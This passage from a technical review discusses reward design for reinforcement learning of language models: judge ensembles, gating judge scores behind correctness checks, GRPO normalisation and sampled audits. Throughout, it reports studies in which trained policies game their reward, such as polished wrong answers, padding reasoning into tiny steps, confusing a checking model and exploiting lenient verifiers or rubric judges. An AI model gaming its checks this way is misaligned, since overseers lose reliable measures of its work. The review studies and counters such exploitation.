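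Asking one judge repeatedly is a weaker form of voting. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computer screens, describes ZeroGUI, a system that queries a model several times about screenshots of the agent's work. ZeroGUI counts a task as done only if the vote is unanimous, and the survey reports that this greatly reduces false acceptances. Repeated queries can filter out a judge's random errors, but probably not consistent ones, such as misreading a certain kind of screen.

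Even two strong models from different developers can agree on a wrong verdict in difficult cases. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 judged whether agents had cheated, and they agreed on 93.6% of the runs. People then labelled 25 mostly difficult cases, and each judge matched 19 of the labels (76%). The two judges agreed on 23 of these cases and were right in 18 of them (78%). If their errors had been independent, they would have been right about 91% of the time when they agreed. The sample is too small and selective for a precise estimate, but it gives no sign that agreement made a verdict much more reliable.

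### Conservative training before the ensemble

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that trying to keep a policy's answers familiar can worsen reward hacking. A developer might try this if judges share errors mainly on unfamiliar answers. They first trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three levels of conservatism, where a higher level holds the policy closer to its starting point. They then trained each version by reinforcement learning on the mean score of three small reward models and tracked its accuracy on GSM8K. They measured hacking damage by adding up how far reward exceeded accuracy, with each taken relative to its starting value. The damage was 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative.

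The average disagreement between the reward models also rose, from 1.80 to 2.09, even though the more conservative policies wrote answers closer to the reward models' training data. If this result holds up, keeping answers close to the judges' training data does not guarantee that the judges will score them reliably.

However, the evidence is weak. With only three settings, the damage would rise in perfect order by chance one time in six. Accuracy was ahead of the reward for most of the training by the paper's own measure, and the damage score leaves out those periods because it ignores negative gaps. In the least conservative run, the gap reached about −3 million, which suggests that the starting accuracy used as the divisor was close to zero.

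Sahoo and colleagues' explanation also has problems. They argue that conservative training makes a policy's answers less varied, which leaves it fewer ways to genuinely improve. But the three policies' answers were almost equally varied before reinforcement learning, and the proof in the appendix implies that greater conservatism should increase variety. The KL penalty during reinforcement learning was also stronger for the more conservative versions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier training. The experiment therefore gives little reason to abandon the KL penalty, which helped in Coste and colleagues' experiments.

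### What diversity helps, and what it costs

Varying the fine-tuning seed is the cheapest way to make judges differ, but it gave the smallest gains in the comparison by Eisenstein and colleagues. Varying the pretraining seed helped more, though few developers can afford to pretrain several language models just to use them as judges. Choosing existing models from different developers avoids that expense, but results from Rentschler and Roberts and from Yue and Vance show that such models can still share important errors.

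Information from outside the judges helped more. Rentschler and Roberts also tried showing the judge the correct answer on a small fraction of the training prompts. When it saw the answer on 10% of prompts, accuracy remained stable during long training, and at 1% accuracy declined only slightly. They think that these prompts anchor the judge's standard of correctness. The size of the reward differences may also contribute. A judge that sees the correct answer can give a wrong one a probability near zero, whose logarithm is a large negative number. This method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so one of these prompts can outweigh many others.

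Yue and Vance replaced the judges with a vote among the policy's own answers. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy and treated an answer as correct if at least 20 samples agreed on it. If no answer had that much support, only "I don't know" earned points. Policies trained on this vote refused to answer just 9% and 11% of the questions about capitals of former states that they knew. On new questions, they scored on average within 0.2 points of policies trained with an answer key. Without a judge, the method can't pass a judge's uncertainty on to the policy, but it depends on the policy's confidence matching its accuracy. In one of six tests, the policy was so overconfident that its score fell 3.4 points short. The method also needs questions with short answers that code can compare.

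A larger ensemble needs more judge calls. The 300-step run that takes 76,800 calls with one judge would take 384,000 with five, or 768,000 if each judge compares every answer with a reference in both orders. Each reward model also takes up memory during training, which is why *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposed estimating uncertainty from a single reward model.

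Another way to save computation is to merge several models into one. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) make eight parallel copies of some of a reward model's layers, train them together on preference data and then average their weights. The merged model takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one. In PPO training with TinyLlama-1.1B, policies trained with the better versions of the merged model generally got higher scores from a larger reward model than policies trained with four-member ensembles, whether the ensembles used the mean, the minimum or the variance penalty. The scores still peaked and then fell, but they stayed well above those from training with a single ordinary reward model. The larger model was trained on the same preference data, so this test, too, would miss biases that it shared with the others.

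Before using an ensemble, a developer can check whether its members make different mistakes by testing them on a sample of the policy's own answers whose correctness is known. Yue and Vance recommend counting rejected correct answers separately for each kind of question, because overall accuracy can hide a category that the judges mostly reject. If there are no labels, they suggest using answers that the untrained policy gives almost every time. In their data, about nine in ten of these answers were right, and the judges rejected 75% of those about former states. Developers can make the same count for the ensemble's combined verdict and compare it with the members' counts to see whether the vote removes any of the errors.

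## What does gating a judge's score behind a correctness check prevent?

When a program can check the answer, developers don't have to rely on judges to catch each other's errors. Tests can establish that code works, but they don't measure how clear the reasoning is, so many developers combine the check with a judge's score. How they combine the two determines whether a wrong answer can still get points from the judge.

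Let V be 1 if an answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. Let J be the judge's score, from 0 to 1, and k the weight it gets. The simplest reward adds the two, V + kJ. A gated reward is V(1 + kJ), so an answer that fails earns nothing. With k = 2, four answers to one prompt get these rewards and GRPO advantages:

| Answer | J | Added | Advantage | Gated | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, plain | 0.2 | 1.4 | −0.12 | 1.4 | +0.37 |
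| Right, polished | 0.8 | 2.6 | +1.27 | 2.6 | +1.47 |
| Wrong, polished | 0.9 | 1.8 | +0.35 | 0 | −0.92 |
| Wrong, plain | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1.50 | 0 | −0.92 |

When the judge's score is added to the correctness reward, training reinforces the polished wrong answer and makes the plain right one slightly less likely. With gating, training makes the polished wrong answer less likely and the plain right one more likely. Gating doesn't change the difference in reward between the two right answers, so a judge that overrates polish can still train the model to prefer the more polished one.

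### Why a smaller weight isn't enough

A developer could instead keep the sum and set k below 1, so that a right answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one less than 1. But on hard prompts, many groups contain no right answer, so V is 0 for every answer and the rewards differ only by kJ. GRPO's division by the standard deviation then cancels k, as it does the weight on an additive length penalty. However small k is, the policy learns only which wrong answers the judge scores higher. With the gated reward, all the answers in such a group earn 0 and the policy learns nothing from them.

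Gating also makes it safer to give a score a large weight. *StructReward* (Li, Sun and Zhao, 2026) gives a correct answer to a visual reasoning problem 0.25 points, plus up to 0.86 if its steps match a reference solution. Only correct answers can earn the step points, but any answer can earn 0.1 for valid formatting. Without this gate, a validly formatted wrong answer with matching steps could earn 0.96, while a validly formatted correct answer that used different steps could earn 0.35. With the gate, the wrong answer earns 0.1. *StructReward* matches the steps with code, but the same arithmetic applies to a judge's score.

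### A hard gate on passing tests

*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy to write out its reasoning and then a program. The reward is 1 point for the right format and 1 point if the program passes every test. A reward model also scores the reasoning from 0 to 1, but this score counts only if the program passes every test.

The reward model learned from synthetic pairs. A larger model wrote some reasoning, then produced improved versions and versions with a deliberate flaw, such as a factual error or a missing step. The reward model was not a strong judge; it picked the better reasoning in 62.6% of 219 hand-checked pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

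The gated score still improved results on a set of coding benchmarks. The starting policy, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, averaged 50.4. Training on tests and format alone raised this to 54.9, and adding the gated score raised it to 58.5. Part of the benefit probably comes from groups in which every program passes, because the test results are then identical and provide no training signal, while the reasoning scores still differ. The gain in mathematics, from 48.0 to 51.5, is less certain, because more than half of it comes from solving two more of the 30 problems in AIME 2024.

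Fan and colleagues isolated the gate's effect by comparing three rewards over 500 training steps. One used the hard gate, one added the reasoning score, and one multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, so that a program passing nine tests out of ten kept 90% of it. The hard gate gave the best results on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and addition gave the worst. With addition, the reasoning score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while coding performance stagnated, whereas the hard gate led to a slow rise in the score and a matching rise in performance.

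This sum weights the tests and the reasoning score equally, so a failing program could at best tie with a passing one. The policy must therefore have exploited the judge in some other way. It may have done so in groups where every program failed, or in groups where most failed and a failing program with well-rated reasoning could still score above the group's average.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, also found harm from adding a model's score to correctness, in their case the average score that a reward model gave to the steps of a mathematics answer. All three policies they trained did worse with this blend than with correctness alone, by 1.4 to 3.1 points on average over eight benchmarks.

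### A judge that sees only verified answers

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, call the judge only after a rule has confirmed the final answer. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, divides the reasoning into steps and labels each one as useful, mechanical, redundant, a needless reversal or an error. The reward for a correct answer with N steps is

useful share × penalties / (1 + 0.5 × ln(N + 1))

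Each bad label has a penalty that multiplies the reward by 1 minus the label's weight times the share of steps with that label. The weights run from 0.05 for mechanical steps to 0.40 for errors. A correct answer with six useful steps, two mechanical, one redundant and one mistaken earns about 0.25, while a wrong answer earns 0.

This formula has no fixed reward for correctness, so the judge can still override the verifier when an answer is correct. A correct answer in which the judge identifies no useful steps earns as little as a wrong one.

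The gated judge came second in a two-stage training run. In the first stage, Qwen3-8B-Instruct practised on hard problems broken into sub-questions, with no judge. The table gives average accuracy on four science and mathematics benchmarks. The last two rows are variants of the second stage that keep the gate but change the judge's reward:

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
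| Verifier only | 55.8 | 6,936 |
| First stage | 65.9 | 6,948 |
| First stage, then gated judge | 66.4 | 5,815 |
| One overall score instead of step labels | 64.0 | 7,277 |
| No term for useful steps | 58.8 | 4,281 |

Most of the improvement came from the sub-questions. The gated judge mainly shortened the answers, though with a second training dataset it also added 2.4 points of accuracy. None of the variants removes the gate, so the experiment doesn't measure what the gate itself contributes.

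The last two rows show a limit of gating. Both variants ended less accurate than their starting checkpoint, even though wrong answers received no reward. Without the term for useful steps, the reward mostly favoured short solutions. Rewards for correct answers therefore taught the policy to write short solutions, which it presumably also did on problems that needed more work.

### A gate that opens gradually

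A hard gate treats an almost correct answer the same as a completely wrong one. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a smooth alternative for a four-billion-parameter search agent. The reward measures correctness with F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how much the answer's wording overlaps with the reference answer. It also includes a bonus for using retrieved information and penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. Code calculates all of these, so the experiment tests gating without a judge.

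Verma first added all the scores together. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50, while the share of test questions answered exactly right fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that the length limit was cutting answers off and doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

The new reward was

F1 + gate × (bonus − penalties), where gate = F1 / (1 + e^(−F1))

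The gate is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.05 at 0.1, 0.31 at 0.5 and 0.73 at 1. An answer with an F1 of 0.5 therefore gets less than half the bonus of one with an F1 of 1. Verma reports that the hacking stopped. In a separate ablation, a run without the gate did not collapse but did worse.

Verma prefers the smooth gate to a hard one partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. That shouldn't matter in GRPO, which uses only the reward's value, not its derivative. Verma's better reason is that the smooth gate gives partly correct answers different rewards, so the policy can learn from them before it gets anything fully right. The ablations of the reward's structure compare the smooth gate with a plain sum and a constant gate, but not with a hard gate.

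The gate also multiplies the penalties, so an agent whose answer has an F1 of 0 loses nothing by searching twenty times. A developer who wants to discourage repeated searching in failed attempts would have to leave the penalty outside the gate.

*ReCode* reported worse results with a soft gate than with a hard one, but its soft gate works differently from Verma's. Fan and colleagues kept the correctness reward all-or-nothing and softened only the gate on the judge's score, so a failing program could earn points for its reasoning but none for the tests it passed. Verma's design first gives partial credit for correctness, then scales the extra terms to that credit.

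### How much does the hard gate add?

Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, give numbers for a hard gate, a soft gate and no gate. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 105 problems, most of which end in a proof, and tested it on 46 others. A judge, o3-mini, compares each proof with a human solution, decides whether it is correct and rates the reasoning from 1 to 5. (The check is therefore itself a model here.) With the hard gate, a correct answer earns

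0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, rating/4)

and a wrong one earns 0. The soft gate lets wrong answers earn something, and the ungated version adds the two terms regardless.

| Gate | Accuracy | Problems solved, of 46 | Wrong answers rated 3 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 45.65% | 21 | 0% |
| Soft | 41.30% | 19 | 18.7% |
| None | 39.13% | 18 | 34.2% |

The differences in accuracy are two and three problems out of 46. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the three runs with the hard gate solved 20, 21 and 22 problems. The order fits the theory, but the test is too small to establish it.

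Tu and colleagues use the last column to measure reward hacking. Read literally, the definition doesn't guarantee a zero with the gate, because the gate changes the reward and not the judge's rating, and the judge can rate a wrong answer as high as 3. But it would be surprising if no wrong proofs reached 3 with the gate when about a third did without it. Tu and colleagues describe the gate as eliminating a false training signal, so they may have counted only ratings that entered the reward. The gate keeps wrong answers' ratings out of the reward, so that count would be zero by construction and wouldn't show whether the policy still writes persuasive wrong proofs.

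Each group has only two answers, and the hard gate and the plain sum differ mainly when both are wrong. The plain sum then reinforces whichever wrong proof the judge prefers, while the gated reward reinforces neither. In a mixed pair, the right answer always scores higher even without a gate, because it earns at least 0.7 and the wrong one at most 0.4. In a pair of right answers, the gate changes nothing.

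### When no answer passes

A hard gate blocks the most judge scores in groups where every answer is wrong, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. If each answer has a probability p of being right, all G answers in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The policy wouldn't learn from these groups with the verifier alone either, so adding a gated judge doesn't make matters worse, but it can't help on the problems where the policy most needs guidance.

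The judge in fact needs at least two correct answers in a group. If only one passes, every other reward is 0, and dividing by the standard deviation gives that answer the same advantage whatever positive reward it earned. For groups of eight, the chances are:

| Chance that one answer is right | None right | Exactly one right | Two or more right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 7% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 66% | 28% | 6% |
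| 20% | 17% | 34% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 3% | 96% |

A policy that solves a problem one time in twenty gets advice from the judge in only 6% of its groups on that problem.

Groups with no right answer are common. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) counted the prompts on which every sampled answer failed. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the share fell from 45.6% of prompts in the MATH dataset to 39.9% after training on the whole dataset once. In the harder DAPO-MATH set, it was 82.9% before training and 78.2% after. A seven-billion-parameter policy did only slightly better.

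### Getting the first answers through

One remedy is partial credit that a program can check, which the first stage of *SCOPE-RL* provides. A teacher model breaks each training problem into sub-questions with known answers, and the policy never sees those answers. If fewer than half of the policy's eight attempts at the original problem succeed, it tries again with the sub-questions in the prompt. Half of the reward depends on how many sub-questions it gets right before its first mistake. It receives the other half only if all the sub-questions and the final answer are right. With four sub-questions, a policy that gets the first two right, the third wrong and the fourth right receives 0.5 × 2/4 = 0.25. The fourth answer adds nothing because it follows a mistake, so guessing at later questions doesn't increase the reward.

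This stage raised accuracy by 10 points, though part of that gain may come from the teacher model's knowledge, since its sub-questions show the policy how to approach a problem. Accuracy reached 66.4% when the gated judge came second, but only 61.0% when Liu, Xu and colleagues mixed the rewards of both stages from the start. They argue that the judge's preferences are of little use until the policy produces enough correct answers to compare.

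Another remedy is to make the training tasks easier. Tu and colleagues put solutions to a problem's earlier parts into the training prompt and removed them at test time. With the hard gate in place, accuracy rose from 30.4% without these hints to 39.1% with hints written by o3-mini and 45.7% with human solutions. In a comparison on three other policies, hints from unrelated problems made almost no difference, so the content of the hints matters, not just the prompt's length. The hint results are better evidence than the gate comparison because the effect appeared in several policies and held up when the researchers resampled the test problems.

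Developers can also fine-tune the policy on worked solutions before reinforcement learning begins. Li, Sun and Zhao use 5,000 examples for this, and Verma recommends it when nearly every attempt scores close to zero for correctness. But in Fan and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning alone lowered the policy's coding average from 50.4 to 39.1. The examples also need checking for shortcuts, since the larger policy's cheating in *Countdown-Code* began with fine-tuning.

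### Using the judge only when every answer fails

*VeriGate* reverses the usual gate by using a reward model only when every answer in a group fails the verifier. If some answers pass and others fail, only the verifier's results count, and if all pass, there is no update. The reward model scores individual reasoning steps. The credit for each step is its own score plus the scores of all later steps in the same answer, so a step gets more credit if good steps follow it. The code then subtracts the group's average credit and divides by the standard deviation.

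Agrawal and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter policy in several ways, and the table gives the average score for each over six mathematics benchmarks. Training with the verifier alone gave 24.8.

| Form of the judge's score | Judge replaces the verifier | Judge used only when all answers fail |
|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| Separate credit for each step | 21.7 | 27.8 |

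Replacing the verifier with the judge seriously hurt performance, but using the judge only on failed groups improved on ordinary verifier-only training by 3.0 points, or 1.6 points for the seven-billion-parameter policy. (The paper's headline figures of 20% and 12% are averages of relative gains.) More than two thirds of the 3.0 points came from a single benchmark, and a variant of GRPO with no judge averaged 26.6. Agrawal and colleagues also tried adding the verifier's result to every step score on all prompts, but raising its weight from 0 to 1 brought no consistent improvement.

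Their result was clearer on hard problems. They trained the small policy only on 2,969 MATH problems on which every answer had failed after a first round of training. It averaged 14.9 on the six benchmarks with only the verifier and 24.7 with step credits. The judge's scores can evidently improve training on problems where a hard gate would have removed them.

This seems to conflict with *ReCode* and *H2R*, where using the judge to score failed answers did harm. One difference is that *VeriGate* ignores the judge on a prompt as soon as one answer passes. If the policy has learned a habit that the judge scores highly but that leads to wrong answers, the verifier can then correct it. *ReCode*'s plain sum counted the judge's score in every group. The ungated version of *H2R* is closer to *VeriGate*, since the judge could decide between wrong answers only when both failed, but a loss of three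 problems out of 46 is weak evidence against *VeriGate*'s approach.

The judge's errors still affect training in groups where its scores determine the advantages. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every step's credit, or multiplying all the credits by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. But a step's credit is the sum of the scores from that step onward, so adding the same amount to every step's score does change the advantages. Suppose two wrong answers have two and four steps, and the judge gives every step 0.5. The credits are 1.0 and 0.5 in the short answer and 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 in the long one. The average is about 1.1, so training reinforces the first two steps of the long answer and discourages both steps of the short one, although all six steps got the same score. A policy could exploit this by writing more steps.

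Agrawal and colleagues checked for exploitation using an outside judge, a second reward model not used in training. A policy trained on one overall score per answer got 0.51 from the training judge and 0.03 from the outside judge. With *VeriGate*, the scores were 0.20 and 0.14. The higher outside score suggests better reasoning, but the verifier passed only 1.6% of the *VeriGate* policy's answers in this test and 1.7% of the other policy's.

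### Good steps in a failed attempt

The gate also prevents the judge from rewarding the correct parts of wrong answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues examined 3,000 wrong answers from training and found that 88% began with at least one correct step. On average, the first mistake came after 34% of the steps.

Outcome-only training can penalize good steps when some answers in a group succeed and others fail. If two answers share their first two steps, but one then makes a mistake and the other succeeds, the update makes the shared steps more likely because of the successful answer and less likely because of the failed one.

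The correct early steps of a failed attempt can be worth keeping. On 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, all 32 of the policy's attempts failed, but when the researchers restarted the policy from the correct beginning of a failed attempt, at least one continuation succeeded. The comparison somewhat favors the restarts, because each beginning got 32 continuations, which gave the policy many more chances in total.

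VPPO uses a step-scoring reward model only to locate the first mistake, which it takes to be the first step scoring below 0.8. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 throughout. In a wrong answer, the text before the mistake gets 0.5 and the rest gets 0. The code then subtracts the group's average reward. Suppose every answer in a group is wrong and the text before the mistake makes up 34% of each one, so the average is 0.17. Ordinary GRPO would get no training signal from this group, but VPPO gives the text before each mistake an advantage of +0.33 and the rest an advantage of −0.17.

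VPPO beat verifier-only training for all three policies, by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average over the eight benchmarks, and took about 1.1 times as long per training step. The first version rewarded everything before the first mistake, and the policy learned to exploit this by splitting its reasoning into many tiny steps, so that more text counted as correct before the step that failed. Liu, Yu and colleagues countered this by withholding the reward from a stretch of text just before the mistake, as long as the prompt. The number of steps fell substantially, and accuracy improved.

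## What can still be exploited when the check is incomplete or is itself a model?

Among answers that pass a correctness check, the judge's score still decides which ones training reinforces. For many tasks, no program can check the answer, so developers use a model as the check. A policy can exploit that model's mistakes too.

### When every answer passes

If all eight answers in a group are correct, but the judge gives four of them 0.50 and the other four 0.52, GRPO assigns them advantages of −1 and +1 because it divides by the standard deviation. A gap of 0.5 would give the same advantages. If the higher-scoring answers differ only in being longer, this group pushes the policy towards length as strongly as a group with four right and four wrong answers pushes it towards correctness.

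The same gap in judge scores hardly matters when some answers fail the check. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 plus the judge's score, and a wrong one gets 0. If a group has two right answers with judge scores of 0.50, two with 0.52, and four wrong answers, the right answers get advantages of +0.99 and +1.01, and the wrong ones get −1.

The judge's influence therefore grows as the policy improves. If the policy solves a problem half the time, all eight answers pass in only 0.4% of groups. This rises to 17% at a success rate of 80%, and to 66% at 95%. As a result, a bias can appear late in training even if the judge hasn't changed.

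*Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in training image generators, where the policy over-optimises for meaningless differences between images with nearly identical scores. The paper calls this an "illusory advantage".

### Caps, thresholds and ties

One possible remedy is to limit how many points the judge can add or subtract. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, do this with a method called HERO. A right answer earns

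1 − β + 2β × (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

where the lowest and highest scores are those of the group's right answers. Wrong answers get a similar range around 0. With small ranges, every right answer earns more than every wrong one.

The cap doesn't solve the problem of small gaps, because the formula stretches any gap to the full range. With β = 0.05, the eight answers above would receive rewards of 0.95 or 1.05. If the training code then divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are again −1 or +1.

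After training with HERO on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 62.0 on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 58.3 for training with the verifier alone and 56.4 with the reward model alone. A small reward range worked best on such problems, and grading the wrong answers helped more than grading the right ones. The benchmark scores measure correctness, so they can't show whether the policy's correct answers became longer or more polished.

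Another option is to ignore small preferences. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained agents to fix software bugs and used the policy itself to compare attempts with the same test result. Their code turns these comparisons into scores, standardises them and ignores any score within half a standard deviation of the average. But because the scores are standardised first, this would not filter out the small difference in the example above. The scores of 0.50 and 0.52 lie about 0.94 standard deviations from their average, so both would count in full.

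Wu and colleagues tested this threshold only on failed attempts. Qwen3-14B fixed 31.0% of bugs after training with tests alone and 33.2% with the full method. Removing the threshold and a related smoothing step lowered the full method's result to 32.0%, a difference about as large as the spread between repeated evaluations. Ranking only the successful attempts also gave 32.0%, and it lowered the share of bugs fixed at least once in three tries from 45.0% to 44.0%. The judge therefore added little where every attempt had already passed.

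In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), the judge can also declare ties. It sorts the answers that passed into tiers, and an answer's extra reward depends on how many others it beats or ties with. If one answer comes first, two tie for second and one comes last, they score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 before the code subtracts the average. If all the answers tie, each gets zero extra reward. Allowing ties keeps tiny differences in score from deciding the ranking, but a judge that consistently prefers polished answers would still put them in the top tier.

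*PAPO* (2026) instead normalises correctness and rubric scores separately, comparing rubric scores only among correct answers. It won 28 of 30 comparisons across five model set-ups and six benchmarks. Separate normalisation keeps wrong answers from earning rubric points, but it can give the judge more influence over correct ones. Even in a group where some answers fail, it turns a 0.02 gap in rubric scores between correct answers into a full-sized difference, unless the rubric part has a small weight.

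### Leaving out the division

Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the gap, so a developer could subtract the mean and skip the division. The eight answers would then have advantages of −0.01 and +0.01. In a group with four right answers worth 1 and four wrong ones worth 0, the advantages would be +0.5 and −0.5, 50 times as large.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested this change in the opposite case, where every attempt in a group fails. Agents based on Qwen3-4B earned 10 points for completing a household task in a text-based game, plus a small reward, with a weight of 0.1, for correctly predicting their next observation. A rule, not a judge, scored the predictions. When every attempt in a group failed, division magnified the prediction reward.

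With division, the agents learned to stay in predictable situations. Their predictions became perfect, and their success rate fell to about 1%, compared with 49.5% without the extra reward. Reducing the weight to 0.01 didn't help. When Wang removed only the division, success recovered to 51.6%. A run with neither the division nor the extra reward reached 52.6%, so the predictions didn't help the agents complete tasks.

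Wang also replaced the prediction reward with random noise of the same size and kept the division. Success fell to 23.4%, but the policy did not collapse. Magnified noise slowed learning, whereas the policy began optimizing a magnified reward when it could control it. Most of these comparisons rest on one run each.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also supports removing the division when a learned judge scores text. Policies trained on a reward model's scores without the division won more comparisons on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard and gave more varied answers. Division does more harm when a judge's errors are large compared with the real differences between answers.

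Removing the division keeps a small bias from having a large effect, but doesn't remove the bias. If the judge scores longer answers 0.02 higher at every step, the policy still drifts towards longer answers, only more slowly, and if the difference is 0.5, the drift can still be fast.

### When the check makes mistakes

Even a program can be an incomplete check, because it may reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. Tao and colleagues tested checkers on 750 answers to mathematics problems, many with complex answer formats. The strictest rule accepted only 10% of the correct answers. The best accepted 68% of them and no wrong ones. A reward model with a low pass mark accepted 92% of the correct answers but also 46% of the wrong ones.

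After training with a rule on problems of this kind, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 47.4 on the four benchmarks, down from 48.2 before reinforcement learning. Training with HERO on the same problems raised the average to 56.8, partly because the reward model could still distinguish between answers that the rule had rejected.

Accepting wrong answers creates a different problem, because the policy can learn to produce more of them. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures this effect on tasks with an exact check, training a four-billion-parameter policy on deliberately degraded versions of the check and scoring every answer with the exact version for comparison. Training on one overly lenient check lowered the true reward in every repeated run, significantly in most, and a second lenient check led to even more exploitation.

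A policy can also find such errors when the check is itself a model. In training experiments described in *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to write outputs that confused the model checking its work, and the developers stopped this by adding a style check.

### A weak judge and a strong one

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI, tracks this kind of exploitation during training on medical and scientific questions. Each question has its own rubric, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met.

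The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in four runs, one for each combination of subject and judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the policies' answers on the same rubrics but supplied no rewards. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

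To measure exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 steps apart. They took the criteria that the training judge marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, then calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. For example, if the policy earns credit for new criteria worth 100 points and all three members reject criteria worth 40 of those points, the exploitation rate is 40%.

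| Subject and judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medical, weak | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, strong | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science, strong | stayed between 19% and 28% |

The training reward rose sharply with the weak judge while the panel's score levelled off, but the two scores rose together with the strong judge. Larger policies were no less prone to exploiting the weak judge. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with that judge on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

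The rate can overstate what a policy has learned to exploit. If a judge makes random errors, it will wrongly credit different criteria at different checkpoints, and each error counts as a new credit. As real improvement slows, these errors make up a larger share of the new credits, so the rate can rise even if the policy isn't learning to mislead the judge.

An outside test suggests that the weak judge eventually made the policy worse. The starting policy scored 0.214 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. Under the weak judge, the score rose to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Under the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. Training with the weak judge therefore helped at first, and the policy later lost only about a fifth of its gain. Each setting had one training run, so some of the difference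 may be due to chance.

The panel isn't a perfect standard either. In a separate test on answers graded by human experts, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, which measured agreement with the experts. The strong judge scored just over 80 and the weak one about 75. Since the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, some of the credits the panel rejected may have been right.

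### How the judges misread the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into categories. The cases divide fairly evenly into three kinds of failure:

- In 36% of cases, the judge credited a criterion with several parts after finding only some of them. If a criterion asks for two symptoms and a treatment, an answer might get credit for the treatment alone.
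- In 35%, the judge treated something implied as if the answer had stated it. An answer that recommends a blood test might get credit for explaining why the patient needs one.
- In 29%, the judge accepted something related but not specific enough, such as a general remark about diet where the criterion asked for a limit on salt.

The weak judge produced about seven times as many of these cases as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. This is another reason to expect judges in an ensemble to share errors. A third of all cases came from criteria that joined two or more requirements, so splitting each requirement into its own criterion should make this mistake harder to make, though the experiments did not test that change.

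A developer could also save money by using a cheap check on every answer and a strong one on a random sample. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) explains why GRPO can make such audits less effective. The code divides each correction by p, the fraction of answers audited, to make up for the answers it doesn't audit, so a caught exploit gets a large negative reward. But when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, one answer in a group of eight can't have an advantage below about −2.5, however large the penalty. The other seven each get about +0.35, including any exploits that the audit missed.

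In an example with four exploits and four ordinary failures, the average push on the exploits was +0.47 without audits and −0.47 when the strong check covered every answer. With occasional audits, it was +0.02, so training did almost nothing to discourage them. The paper's solution is to audit whole groups, calculate the resulting change in the advantages, and only then scale up that change to compensate for the unaudited groups.

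### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Measuring the exploitation rate requires three expensive models to grade every criterion at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities.

They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric in the prompt:

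gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

Both averages are per token. If they are −1.1 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means the policy already tends to write the kind of answer it would write if it could see the rubric.

The gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97 in all four runs. Under the weak judge, the gap peaked partway through training and then levelled off or reversed. Its peak was always within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it could not be used to tell when to stop.

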